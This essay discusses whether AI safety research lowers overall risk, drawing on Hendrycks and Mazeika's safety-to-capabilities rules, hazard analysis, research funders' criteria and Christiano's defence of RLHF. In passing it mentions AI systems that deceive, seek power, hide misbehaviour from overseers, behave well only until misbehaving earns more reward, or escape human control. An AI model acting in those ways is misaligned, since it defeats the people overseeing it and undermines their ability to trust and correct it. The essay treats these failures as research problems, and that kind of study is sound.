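# Does a piece of AI safety research reduce risk? Weighing gains in safety against gains in capability

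## What safety research and capabilities research are, and why the difference matters

AI safety research is meant to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Capabilities research is meant to make the same systems better at the tasks people give them. The two overlap a good deal, because a method developed for safety can also make a model more accurate, easier to sell, or easier to trust with important work. More capable and more widely used systems can do more damage, so some safety research may increase the risk of harm.

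*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, 2022) argues that safety researchers should improve safety relative to general capabilities, and should measure both. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. There are competing proposals.

### A model that makes fewer false statements

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI changed the models that most ChatGPT users talk to. *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions that called for factual detail. Answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for paying subscribers, than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users. OpenAI gave only these relative figures, so readers cannot tell whether the share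 of Sol's answers with errors fell from 50% to about 16%, or from 5% to less than 2%.

Confident false answers like these are called hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that models produce them because standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Reducing hallucinations clearly helps someone who asks a chatbot about a tax deadline or a drug interaction.

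Accuracy is also good for sales. In its August product announcement, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats with Luna, in a service that it said a billion people use every week. At the launch of GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI had called that model "smarter and more accurate." VentureBeat, covering the earlier GPT-5.3 Instant, judged that accuracy had overtaken performance as the company's selling point. Google's newest model also combines capability with accuracy. Martindale (2026) reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly beat its rival Claude Opus 5.5 on benchmarks and was also the least likely to hallucinate.

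A company trained a model to get fewer things wrong, and in the same week the model became safer to rely on, more useful and more widely available. The 62% and 68% figures don't show whether overall risk fell, because they describe single answers. Risk also depends on how many answers people ask for, what they do with them and what else the improved model can now do.

### Safety metrics and general capabilities

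Hendrycks and Mazeika use *general capabilities* to mean how well a model does on ordinary tasks of many kinds, such as answering questions, reasoning, planning and coding. They specify ordinary tasks because the no free lunch theorem implies that no learning method beats any other on average over every task that can be defined mathematically. A measure of general ability therefore has to be limited to tasks people care about.

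A *safety metric* is a number meant to track one safety property, such as how well a system detects unfamiliar inputs or how often its answers contain a factual error. Each metric covers only part of safety, and two can move in opposite directions. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, by then the free model in ChatGPT, to make it briefer and less flattering. Flattery is a safety problem; OpenAI had withdrawn an update in April 2025 for being too sycophantic, and one user from that period described ChatGPT supporting a decision to stop taking a medicine. But the new Luna made more factual errors than the version it replaced on all six of OpenAI's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), and its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. It still made fewer errors than the August model. OpenAI's note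 on the update included no comparative results for flattery, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

Suppose a researcher starts with model A and tries to improve its score on a safety metric. The result might be model B, which scores better on safety but is otherwise no more able than A, or model C, which scores better on safety and everything else. Hendrycks and Mazeika call model C's added ability a *capabilities externality*, meaning a gain in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety research. Such gains have a mixed effect on safety, and Hendrycks and Mazeika do not claim that they are bad in themselves. A more intelligent model may avoid more mistakes, but it may also be better at destructive work.

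Capabilities research can also improve safety. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad body of data, makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of how well they cope with attacks and unfamiliar inputs. An agent with a better internal picture of its surroundings gets more done and has fewer accidents. Training a model on what users prefer may mostly make it smarter, because users prefer smarter models, even though it can look like teaching the model human values. We therefore can't classify research as safety or capabilities by the name of its method or the researcher's intentions.

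GPT-5.6 Sol looks more like model C than model B. OpenAI attributed its better record to better use of the sources it finds, which is as much a research skill as a safety property. The comparison was also between two different models, so the 68% includes any general improvement from one to the other. Accuracy, one part of truthfulness, is itself a general capability.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

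What a safety researcher ultimately wants to lower is *overall risk*: the expected harm from AI of every kind, once one counts everything that a piece of research changes. To break that down, Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow an equation from hazard analysis, the discipline that engineers use to keep chemical plants and aircraft from killing people:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, and the hazard term in the equation represents how severe and how common it is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard damages them on contact. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the risk from a leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from where people live (exposure), or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

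Hendrycks and Mazeika fit the main kinds of safety research to the same terms:

- Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, and so lowers vulnerability.
- Monitoring research helps people spot misuse or hidden behaviour, and so lowers exposure.
- Alignment research makes the systems themselves less hazardous, for instance less inclined to deceive or to seek power.
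- Systemic safety research deals with the wider setting, such as malicious uses of AI and poor collective judgement, and can lower all three factors.

The equation is notional, since its "×" means only that the factors interact and nobody has units for them. But made-up numbers can show how a single result can push the factors in different directions. In this example, the hazard is confident false answers, and each factor is 1 before the August update. If OpenAI's figure for Luna carries over to everyday use, hazard drops to 0.38. Unlimited free chats raise exposure, and we assume that people now ask twice as many questions of this sort. People may also stop checking answers after a long run of good ones, so we assume that each false answer is 50% more likely to do harm. Risk is then 0.38 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.14, a rise of 14%. If exposure rises by only 50% and people are as careful as before, risk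 is 0.38 × 1.5 = 0.57, a fall of 43%.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how people behave, and OpenAI tested only the model's answers. It also depends on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened otherwise. People would have taken some of the extra questions to a worse chatbot or a bad website, and for those questions the new model is a net gain.

That calculation covers one hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the equation to each hazard separately, then add up the results, weighted by each hazard's likelihood. A model that handles sources better will also handle them better for a fraudster, and the risk from fraud has its own hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The update could therefore reduce the harm from false answers while increasing the harm from misuse, and it lowers overall risk only if the weighted total falls.

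The rarest and worst hazards are harder to weigh. In a longer version of the equation, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide by the *ability to cope*, meaning the ability to recover after something goes wrong. They note that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a very powerful AI system, which makes the risk infinite. Taken literally, the equation then can't be used to compare research, since every piece that touches such a hazard gets an infinite score. Their method of counting reliability in "nines" works better here. A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each further nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold, and one can ask whether any piece of research adds or removes nines.

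Much of the later disagreement comes from this weighting. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely will mostly notice that the August update led to fewer wrong answers about medicine, while someone who thinks it is likely will want to know whether the same work brought more powerful systems closer.

### Differential technological development

The idea of sorting technologies by their effect on risk, and speeding some of them up, is older than the current AI industry. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that if a technology is feasible and could make a lot of money, somebody will probably develop it despite a ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could end humanity. People can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order.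 Bostrom therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangers of others, and called this *differential technological development*.

In biotechnology that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology it meant having defences in place before many independent powers could attack. Bostrom considered advances that helped attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them and so gained an edge over its enemies.

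Bostrom put artificial superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help with the other threats, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The same principle can thus support faster or slower AI development, depending on which risks one thinks AI would reduce and whether its own dangers shrink if people have longer to prepare.

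Twenty years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika cited Bostrom's paper when they wrote that safety researchers can "differentially" improve safety while others advance general capabilities. Bostrom compared one technology with another. A vaccine and a weapon, for example, are separate objects that different people can fund or refuse to fund. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two properties of the same AI system, and a single change to its training may improve both. Their model C closely resembles Bostrom's neutral advance. They ask for *differential safety progress*, an improvement in safety beyond what the usual growth in capabilities would have brought.

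Sandbrink et al. (2024) kept to the broader version in *Risk-sensitive innovation*. They took low-emission technology as a precedent, where managing the timing of inventions can soften a global harm, and applied the lesson to synthetic biology and AI. They favour bringing forward defences, safety features, and substitutes for riskier technologies. They say the approach works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and somebody can change when it arrives. They call both "sometimes viable", which is a modest claim, and foresight looks especially hard when the same training run produces both the protective and the dangerous effects.

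Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) have since applied this idea to research that AI systems carry out themselves. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, they warn that automation may speed up capabilities more than safety, partly because safety is harder to measure, especially if a system tries to hide its misbehaviour. They want AI companies to track how progress in automating safety research compares with progress in automating capabilities research, starting with tests of research skill and staff surveys.

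### The question in late 2026

New models now arrive within days of each other. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it says run up to 30% faster than the previous versions and cost 20% less (Digital Journal, *Anthropic launches powerful new models ahead of Wall Street debut*, 2026). By 18 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Lower prices lead to more use, which increases exposure to the models' risks.

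According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by scientists on which technical safety research matters most, capabilities, deployment and revenues are all rising faster than the ability to measure and manage the risks. As a further reason to fund such research, it says that uncertainty about safety is holding back adoption. That is probably true, but if so, research that removes the doubts will also put AI into more places, including some where the doubts were justified.

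AI systems do a growing share of the work of building AI. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Google's parent company that AI generates half of Google's new code, and note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the research group Forethought, observes that leading companies increasingly talk about having an AI system design and build its successor. This makes capabilities externalities matter more, because a model made better at coding or research for the sake of safety can also help make the next model more capable.

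People who accept everything up to this point still take four different positions on which safety research is worth doing. Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that safety research should raise safety relative to general capabilities, and that researchers should measure both. Defenders of useful safety work hold that a method can be well worth developing even if it also makes AI systems more capable or easier to sell. A more sceptical group holds that safety research can raise risk without adding any capability. Advocates of selective secrecy hold that researchers should do some safety work but not publish it.

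## The case for raising safety relative to capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika start from an old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable, inquisitive, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest, just or kind. Greater intelligence or a particular skill can therefore help or harm safety. A system that plans further ahead may act more prudently and avoid steps it can't undo, but it can also achieve more difficult goals, whatever those goals are.

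Their argument then runs as follows:

1. A gain in general capabilities can lower risk or raise it.
2. Research that improves a safety metric often improves general capabilities too.
3. A better safety metric is therefore not enough to show that overall risk has fallen.
4. Safety researchers should show that they have improved safety relative to general capabilities.

The warning about safety metrics is hard to dispute, but the recommendation at the end follows only if a better balance between safety and capabilities means less risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat the balance as a way to show that total risk has fallen. They don't argue for that link separately, and it holds only under fairly special conditions.

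### Models A, B and C

The accompanying figure plots models A, B and C by safety metric and general capabilities. B improves on the original model, A, only in safety, while C improves on it in both, so a researcher who published only the safety metric could make B and C look equally good.

Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer B because its effect on safety is clearer. They also hold that C does not improve the balance between safety and capabilities, even though its safety metric has gone up, because its safety has only kept pace with its capabilities.

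Whether anyone can build a model like B is an empirical question, and Hendrycks and Mazeika offer one example from anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike those a model learned from so that it can raise an alarm or hand over to a person. They plotted image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and by how well they detect anomalies. More accurate classifiers generally detect anomalies better, so one way to make "safety progress" is to build a better classifier. But some methods improve detection more than this trend predicts, with little change in accuracy. If the trend held, even a classifier that labelled every picture correctly would score only about 88% on detection, where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect.

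This shows that safety and capabilities can vary independently for one property of one kind of model. It is weaker evidence about properties such as honesty in a system that can reason about its own situation.

### A weak rule and a strict rule

Hendrycks and Mazeika make two recommendations. The *weak rule* is to raise the ratio of safety to general capabilities, which allows a researcher to make a model more capable as long as safety improves by more. The *strict rule* is to avoid capabilities externalities, so that general capabilities stay about the same. They address the weak rule to safety researchers in general and suggest the strict rule to those who want to be more cautious. They justify the extra caution by arguing that safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default.

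Neither rule implies that capabilities research is bad. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect humanity to eventually need more capable AI to reach its full potential, and they warn against treating safety and capabilities as opposing camps. They want capabilities researchers to concentrate on the benefits of AI, and safety researchers on rare but very damaging failures. They compare safety researchers to information security engineers, who work alongside other software engineers without trying to stop them from writing software.

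Following the strict rule would still change what some safety researchers do. Some try to teach models what people value by training them on users' preferences, which may mostly make the models smarter. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest modelling more lasting human values instead, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, along with considerations shared by ethical theories. A model of these contains less information about how to do ordinary tasks. This work could still increase capabilities, though, if researchers decided that judging the consequences of actions required a better general-purpose predictor of the world and then built one.

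### When a higher ratio means lower risk

The ratio is a stand-in for risk, and some made-up numbers can show when it is a good one. Suppose that we could score safety and general capabilities on two scales, and that model A gets 10 on both. Suppose also that risk rises with capabilities and falls with safety. Many formulas fit that description, including these two:

- Risk = capabilities² ÷ safety, where capabilities have the greater weight.
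- Risk = capabilities ÷ safety², where safety has the greater weight.

The table applies both formulas to models A, B and C, and to two more models, D and E. The risk figures can be compared only within a column.

| Model | Capabilities | Safety | Safety ÷ capabilities | Risk = capabilities² ÷ safety | Risk = capabilities ÷ safety² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: starting point | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.100 |
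| B: only safety rises | 10 | 13 | 1.30 | 7.7 | 0.059 |
| C: both rise equally | 13 | 13 | 1.00 | 13.0 | 0.077 |
| D: safety rises more | 13 | 16 | 1.23 | 10.6 | 0.051 |
| E: capabilities rise more | 13 | 12 | 0.92 | 14.1 | 0.090 |

Model D satisfies the weak rule because its ratio rises from 1 to 1.23. Yet if capabilities have the greater weight, its risk rises from 10 to 10.6. Model E breaks the weak rule, but its risk falls from 0.100 to 0.090 if safety has the greater weight.

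Capabilities rise by a factor of 1.3 in both models D and E, but risk falls only in E. In D, the formula squares capabilities, so that factor becomes 1.69, and safety has to exceed 16.9 for risk to fall below its starting level. Safety reaches only 16. In E, the formula squares safety, so safety has to grow by a factor of only √1.3, or about 1.14, to break even. The threshold is therefore about 11.4, and safety reaches 12.

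More generally, if risk = capabilitiesᵃ ÷ safetyᵇ, with *a* and *b* both positive, the ratio of safety to capabilities is a reliable guide to risk only when *a* = *b*. Risk then depends only on the ratio, so a 10% rise in safety exactly offsets a 10% rise in capabilities. That is a strong assumption, since it would make a weak chatbot exactly as dangerous as a system able to design a new pathogen if the two had the same ratio.

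People who disagree about the dangers of AI will also disagree about these weights. Someone who expects a very capable system to escape human control may give capabilities more weight, at least beyond some point, and so find the weak rule too lenient, while someone who worries mainly about errors in today's products may find it too strict. Both formulas also assume that extra capabilities always raise risk when safety stays the same. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't claim this, since they think more capable AI might help people make wiser decisions.

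Model B has lower risk than model A under both formulas, and would under any formula in which more safety means less risk at a given level of capabilities. The best argument for the strict rule is therefore that a researcher can follow it without knowing the weights. But a researcher who follows the rule will sometimes turn down the better option. For example, if safety has the greater weight, model D has lower risk than B (0.051 against 0.059), but the strict rule excludes it.

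The comparison with model A also leaves out what other developers do. If they were going to bring capabilities to 13 anyway, and safety would otherwise have stayed at 10, risk under the first formula would have been 16.9, so getting to model D's 10.6 would be a large improvement. Defenders of useful safety work rely heavily on this kind of comparison.

### Two quantities without a common unit

The numbers so far have come from imaginary scales. Real safety metrics and measures of general capabilities have no common unit. The safety metric might be a detection score, and the capabilities measure might be the share of pictures a model labels correctly or its score in a video game. A ratio of 1 between such figures is meaningless and doesn't mark a point at which a model is safe enough.

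Whether the ratio rises or falls can depend on where the safety scale's zero is set, though not on its units, since multiplying every safety score by the same number doesn't affect the direction of change. Suppose that a new method raises a classifier's accuracy from 70% to 80% and its anomaly detection score from 80% to 88%. The ratio falls from 1.14 to 1.10. But random guessing scores 50% on the detection scale, so it would be just as reasonable to count only the points above 50. Detection then goes from 30 to 38, and the ratio rises from 0.43 to 0.48. The same results therefore fail the weak rule on the first scale and pass it on the second.

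The ratio can also reward researchers for progress that would have happened anyway. If models with capabilities of 10 normally have a safety score of 10, and models with capabilities of 13 normally have one of 16, then Model D is exactly as safe as one would expect from its capabilities. It shows no differential safety progress, even though its ratio has gone up.

Comparing a method with the usual trend, as in the anomaly detection plot, avoids both of these problems. A model that lies above a straight trend line stays above it no matter where the scales start. This comparison also fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's reasoning better than the ratio does, and they use "ratio" loosely. But a model above the trend can still be riskier than its predecessor if it is also much more capable. The comparison shows who added something to safety, which helps in deciding whose research to support, but it doesn't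 show the effect on overall risk.

### What happens when the field grows

Supporters of the strict rule also argue that exceptions become riskier as more researchers make them. A small team with good judgement might reasonably accept some increase in capabilities as a side effect of work that greatly improves safety. If thousands of researchers do the same, the outcome depends on each of them judging well, often while their employers and careers reward capability gains. Small capability gains also add up, and any AI company can combine the published ones. Recruiting more safety researchers would then bring forward the systems those researchers are worried about.

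On this view, a large research community cannot safely take up research that regularly advances capabilities. The rest of the machine learning field is already working on general capabilities, so safety researchers should pick problems they can study with existing models. Supporters of the strict rule count more than a dozen such lines of research, including work on resisting attacks, which has almost never made models more accurate.

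The strict rule has an advantage in a large field, because an outsider can check a claim of "no change in capabilities" more easily than a claim that a trade was worthwhile. The argument's strength depends on what the recruits would have done otherwise. A graduate student who would have spent a career making models more capable will probably do less harm as a safety researcher, even if their methods have some side effects. The worry applies more to people who would have stayed out of AI if concern about safety hadn't drawn them in.

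### More capable models, racing and false confidence

Some researchers object that they have to advance capabilities such as reasoning or truth-finding before they can study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that this seems neither robustly good for safety nor necessary. Many important safety problems are neglected, unlike general capabilities, and researchers can make progress on them now. Safety researchers can leave others to build stronger models and study those models once they exist.

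AI companies have kept supplying more capable models, and new ones now arrive days apart. But safety researchers who have to wait for a commercial model may first see a problem at about the time the public gets the model. The answer also depends on there being enough good problems to study with current systems. If safety research stalled because it needed more capable models, there would be more reason to accept some capabilities externalities.

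Teams that trust their own motives raise another objection. They argue that since somebody will build very powerful AI, it had better be them, so they must advance capabilities faster than their competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika strongly doubt that any team can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if a team could, it might reduce risk more by putting the additional resources into safety research.

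The doubt about lasting leads looks sound, since Anthropic and OpenAI have often released new models close together, although release dates are only a rough guide to who is ahead. The claim about resources is harder to assess because a leading company might be able to influence regulation or its competitors' habits, and Hendrycks and Mazeika don't weigh that influence against the safety research the same resources could have funded. They say only that racing is "not necessarily" the better choice, which puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to race.

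Critics also say that safety work will make AI seem safer than it is, and so lead companies to deploy it earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many companies clearly lack credible safety efforts, and that some have no safety research team. They add that the field should guard against a false sense of security in the future, as other industries do.

This is their least satisfying answer, because a company can do too little safety research and still be too reassured by it. They in effect accept that false confidence could do harm, but postpone dealing with it. False confidence is also a problem for the strict rule, because a model like B can lead to it. If a better safety score persuades a developer to deploy the model in more places, exposure rises with no change in capabilities, and applying either rule would not reveal the increase.

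### What funders exclude

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, adopted a condition close to the weak rule. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) excluded proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks. Working with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the agency planned to spend $20 million over two years on the safety of systems with machine learning components.

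The condition would exclude a team that made a self-driving car's vision more accurate and then pointed out that cars with better vision have fewer crashes, but not a team with a genuine safety result and a large capabilities externality. NSF suggested that safety might sometimes require methods for inspecting a model's internal logic and altering it directly to improve performance. Other developers could use such methods simply to get better performance. Applicants had to describe their system, justify and explain their safety plan, and say how they would validate it, but they did not have to measure side effects on general capabilities.

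NSF also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries. Much of that research would easily have satisfied the strict rule, so concern about externalities alone can't explain the programme's boundaries.

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to eleven projects. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison proposed to detect data outside the normal range, which is close to the anomaly detection example. A team at the University of Virginia planned to stress-test the software of autonomous vehicles in rare but realistic situations, then improve it to keep the failures from recurring. Both projects have a clear safety target, though the Virginia team's work could also give carmakers a better product.

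In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, invited proposals with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the British research agency ARIA. The call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, sought research on the safety of AI agents that belong to different people or companies and interact with one another. It offered up to $1 million per project, with applications due by 8 August.

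The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* makes a project ineligible if its main contribution is a system that performs better at a task and its safety analysis is secondary or comes afterwards, "regardless of framing". The rule targets what critics call *safetywashing*, which means presenting a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety, on purpose or not. It leaves a gap, because the foundation excludes work aimed mainly at capabilities only when that work lacks "a clear safety motivation", and well-motivated work can still have negative externalities.

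The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners use another selection criterion that may be more effective, which is whether a market or coordination failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. Companies already pay for capabilities, so this criterion should exclude much capabilities research without anyone having to compute a ratio.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has a version of the ratio that compares two sorts of capabilities. An agent that understands others well can cooperate with them or deceive them, and one that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. The foundation therefore wants to advance abilities that raise welfare across many settings, relative to those that are equally useful for manipulation and coercion. This version is useful because it separates more dangerous capabilities from less dangerous ones, which a single score for all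 capabilities does not.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used a different criterion in its 2025 call for technical safety research, the *TAIS RFP*. One of the call's 21 research areas concerned inputs that make a model break its developer's rules. Applicants in that area had to study cases in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal. Hallucinations, misunderstandings and honest mistakes did not qualify, because the funder expected them to become less common as models became more capable. OpenAI's work on factual errors would have fallen outside that area, even if it helped many users.

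This applies Hendrycks and Mazeika's neglectedness argument by directing safety money to problems that greater capability won't fix. But Open Philanthropy did not try to avoid capabilities externalities in every part of the call. It invited work on getting the best possible performance out of a model during tests, and noted that strong versions of this could be used to increase the model's capabilities. It also hoped for new tests that would record changes in general capabilities alongside rule-breaking, though it wanted them to detect losses in capability rather than gains.

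## The case for safety work that also makes AI systems more useful

A safety researcher who followed the strict rule in 2017 would probably have avoided reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This trains a system to do what people want, which makes it both better behaved and easier to sell.

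Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and the start of 2021, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Most of his reasons would apply equally to other safety methods that make AI systems more useful.

### Building the simple version first

Christiano expected RLHF to run into trouble eventually. People find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system might behave well until it could do serious damage too quickly for anyone to correct it. He hoped to deal with these problems through more elaborate methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. But debate also relies on costly human judgements, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on such judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper flaws.

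Christiano wanted to show that the simple version of RLHF worked. It is hard to persuade people to study a speculative flaw in a method that nobody has built, particularly when existing models have plenty of ordinary faults. Building the method also tests theories about how it will fail. Christiano thinks researchers learn more by watching RLHF than by arguing about it, and that the safety community takes some weak arguments too seriously. In his view, much of the earlier alignment research dealt with problems that would matter only if RLHF needed an impractical number of human ratings.

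Christiano also wanted safety researchers to gain engineering experience. Critics often dismiss a safety proposal as too complicated to work in practice, and he replies that engineers get complicated things to work by taking small steps and seeing what happens. Researchers who avoided every problem whose solution would make AI more useful might do no engineering at all, and would then be badly prepared to put a better safety method into practice.

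Christiano's own experience casts some doubt on the first of these arguments. Most of the methods meant to follow RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. He had expected interesting results from much smaller models, and says he was wrong by about a factor of 100. RLHF was less valuable as a step toward those methods if they were still years from working. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on approaches that suited small models, which he calls the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact.

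### How much a small field can speed up AI

Christiano's main answer to the worry that safety work speeds up AI is that safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed it up, so they probably contribute little to its overall progress. Each additional researcher also adds less when many people are already working on the same thing.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply from a company working on AI alignment, objects that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher reasoned this way. Christiano responded with a simple model of the whole field, which uses three numbers:

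- *A* is the number of researchers working on existential safety, as a share of all AI researchers.
- *B* is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities when they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly.
- *C* is the number of months of safety progress needed to make up for bringing capabilities forward by one month.

The harm from side effects, as a share of the benefit from safety work, is then *A* × *B* × *C*. Christiano guessed 10% for *B*, 10 for *C*, and either 1% or 10% for *A*, depending on how broadly one defines safety research. With the higher value of *A*, a year of safety work brings capabilities forward by 0.1 × 0.1 × 12 = 0.12 months, or a little under four days. Multiplying by *C* gives a loss of 1.2 months of safety progress, which is 10% of the 12 months gained.

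The result is very sensitive to *B*, as the table shows with *C* kept at 10.

| Value of *B* | Cost as a share of benefit if *A* = 1% | Cost as a share of benefit if *A* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Christiano's guess) | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano thinks many people in the safety community would put *B* at about 100%, and often at about 1,000% for good alignment work. He accepts that at 1,000%, capabilities externalities would be a major consideration in choosing projects. At his own figure they are worth some thought, and when two topics are otherwise equal, he favours the one with smaller externalities.

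He then lowers his estimate to about 1% of the value of safety work, because cheaper computing, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people also speed up AI. He attributes less than 30% of the acceleration to capabilities research. Avoiding useful topics would also set back safety work. He guesses that giving up 30% of possible topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics and get in one another's way.

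The model accounts for Conjecture's point about cumulative effects, since *A* already includes every safety researcher. Its weakness is that *B* is an average. If one project in a hundred speeds up AI enormously and the rest have no effect on its pace, a low average is a poor guide to whether to start that one project. RLHF may have been such a project, and estimates of its effect differ widely.

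Conjecture has a better objection, which is that the researchers who choose these numbers have incentives to favor capability work. Capability gains bring investment, publications and prestige, and one group can pursue them without the agreement of any other, so researchers are likely to justify such work too easily. That is a good reason to distrust a researcher's low estimate of *B* for their own project. Conjecture also wants the case for such work to be overwhelming, but it aimed this standard at people who advance capabilities on purpose. Very little research that advances them only as a side effect could meet it.

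Christiano is also more worried about deliberate advances. He thinks safety-minded people sped up AI more by training large language models, especially GPT-3, than through RLHF.

### Gains that others would collect later

Christiano argues that if safety researchers held back useful methods, they would build up an *overhang*, unused potential in existing systems that someone could release quickly. People would underestimate what AI systems could do and invest less, and progress would then speed up abruptly once they realised their mistake. He would prefer the first AI systems able to transform society to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because developers who start from low spending have more room to scale up suddenly.

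He also finds it unwise to delay AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. The tactic might keep taxes down, but it would make each tax do more harm.

Conjecture argues that using up an overhang amounts to discovering capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step. Conjecture says that a small circle of people around the game *AI Dungeon* knew the trick for several years before it spread and AI companies trained models to use it, and that this delay slowed progress drastically. Christiano replied that the delay made almost no difference, because the trick became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, and researchers inside AI companies had already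 discussed it many times.

Neither of them measured the delay, so the example is limited evidence. An overhang does suggest that holding back a method delays progress less than it first appears to, because some of the lost progress is made up later. Judging whether all of it is made up, and whether time is worth more to safety researchers later, requires a model of how AI progress and safety work affect each other.

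### What counts as progress on alignment

Christiano does not defend everything that goes by the name of RLHF research. He rejects the "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and wants researchers to explain how their work helps with an important failure. Several kinds of work meet his standard:

- making failures rarer in high-stakes settings, where developers can't wait for examples to train on;
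- getting correct answers from a system on questions that its human supervisors can't easily judge;
- fixing cases in which a model seems to know something, or to know what people want, but says or does something else;
- deliberately producing small examples of serious failures, such as a system that behaves well only until it can get more reward by misbehaving.

Using human ratings to give a chatbot a more pleasant style would not meet this standard, even if the ratings improved a great deal, and both Christiano and Hendrycks would reject it as safety research. They disagree about work that fixes a serious failure and also makes the model more useful. Hendrycks would want the researchers to look for a way to avoid the capability gain, while Christiano would usually tell them to go ahead.

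### Christiano and Hendrycks on useful safety research

The two of them argued about this in the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. In that January 2023 interview, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea that capabilities research is bad and alignment research is good. He called them "almost the same thing" and said that progress on each had helped the other.

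Christiano disagreed with part of this. More capable systems may better understand that people don't want to be hurt, but he was most concerned about systems that would try to hurt people anyway. The risk from these systems depends on how safe they are at a given level of capability. Reaching that level sooner doesn't reduce the risk, because weaker systems wouldn't have killed anyone. He agreed that smarter systems make fewer dangerous mistakes, such as crashing a car or misreading a military situation, but he thought such mistakes were a small part of the potential harm from OpenAI's research.

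He also agreed that safety and usefulness often go together, and gave RLHF and robustness as examples. Avoiding all such work would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in adoption.

Hendrycks replied that many research topics improve safety without improving general capabilities. His examples were most research on resisting attacks, anomaly detection, methods for seeing how a model works internally, the honesty research done so far, and the search for trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. He wrote that raising safety relative to capabilities is the right goal, but that researchers should stay close to the strict rule in everyday decisions because competition and wishful thinking can distort their judgement.

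In the comments under the interview, Christiano answered that unreliability stops companies from using AI for many purposes, so any method that makes real systems more reliable also makes them more valuable. He expected honesty research to have a huge commercial effect because confident false statements are also a major obstacle. Research into a model's internal workings often has some commercial effect too, especially if it reveals something important.

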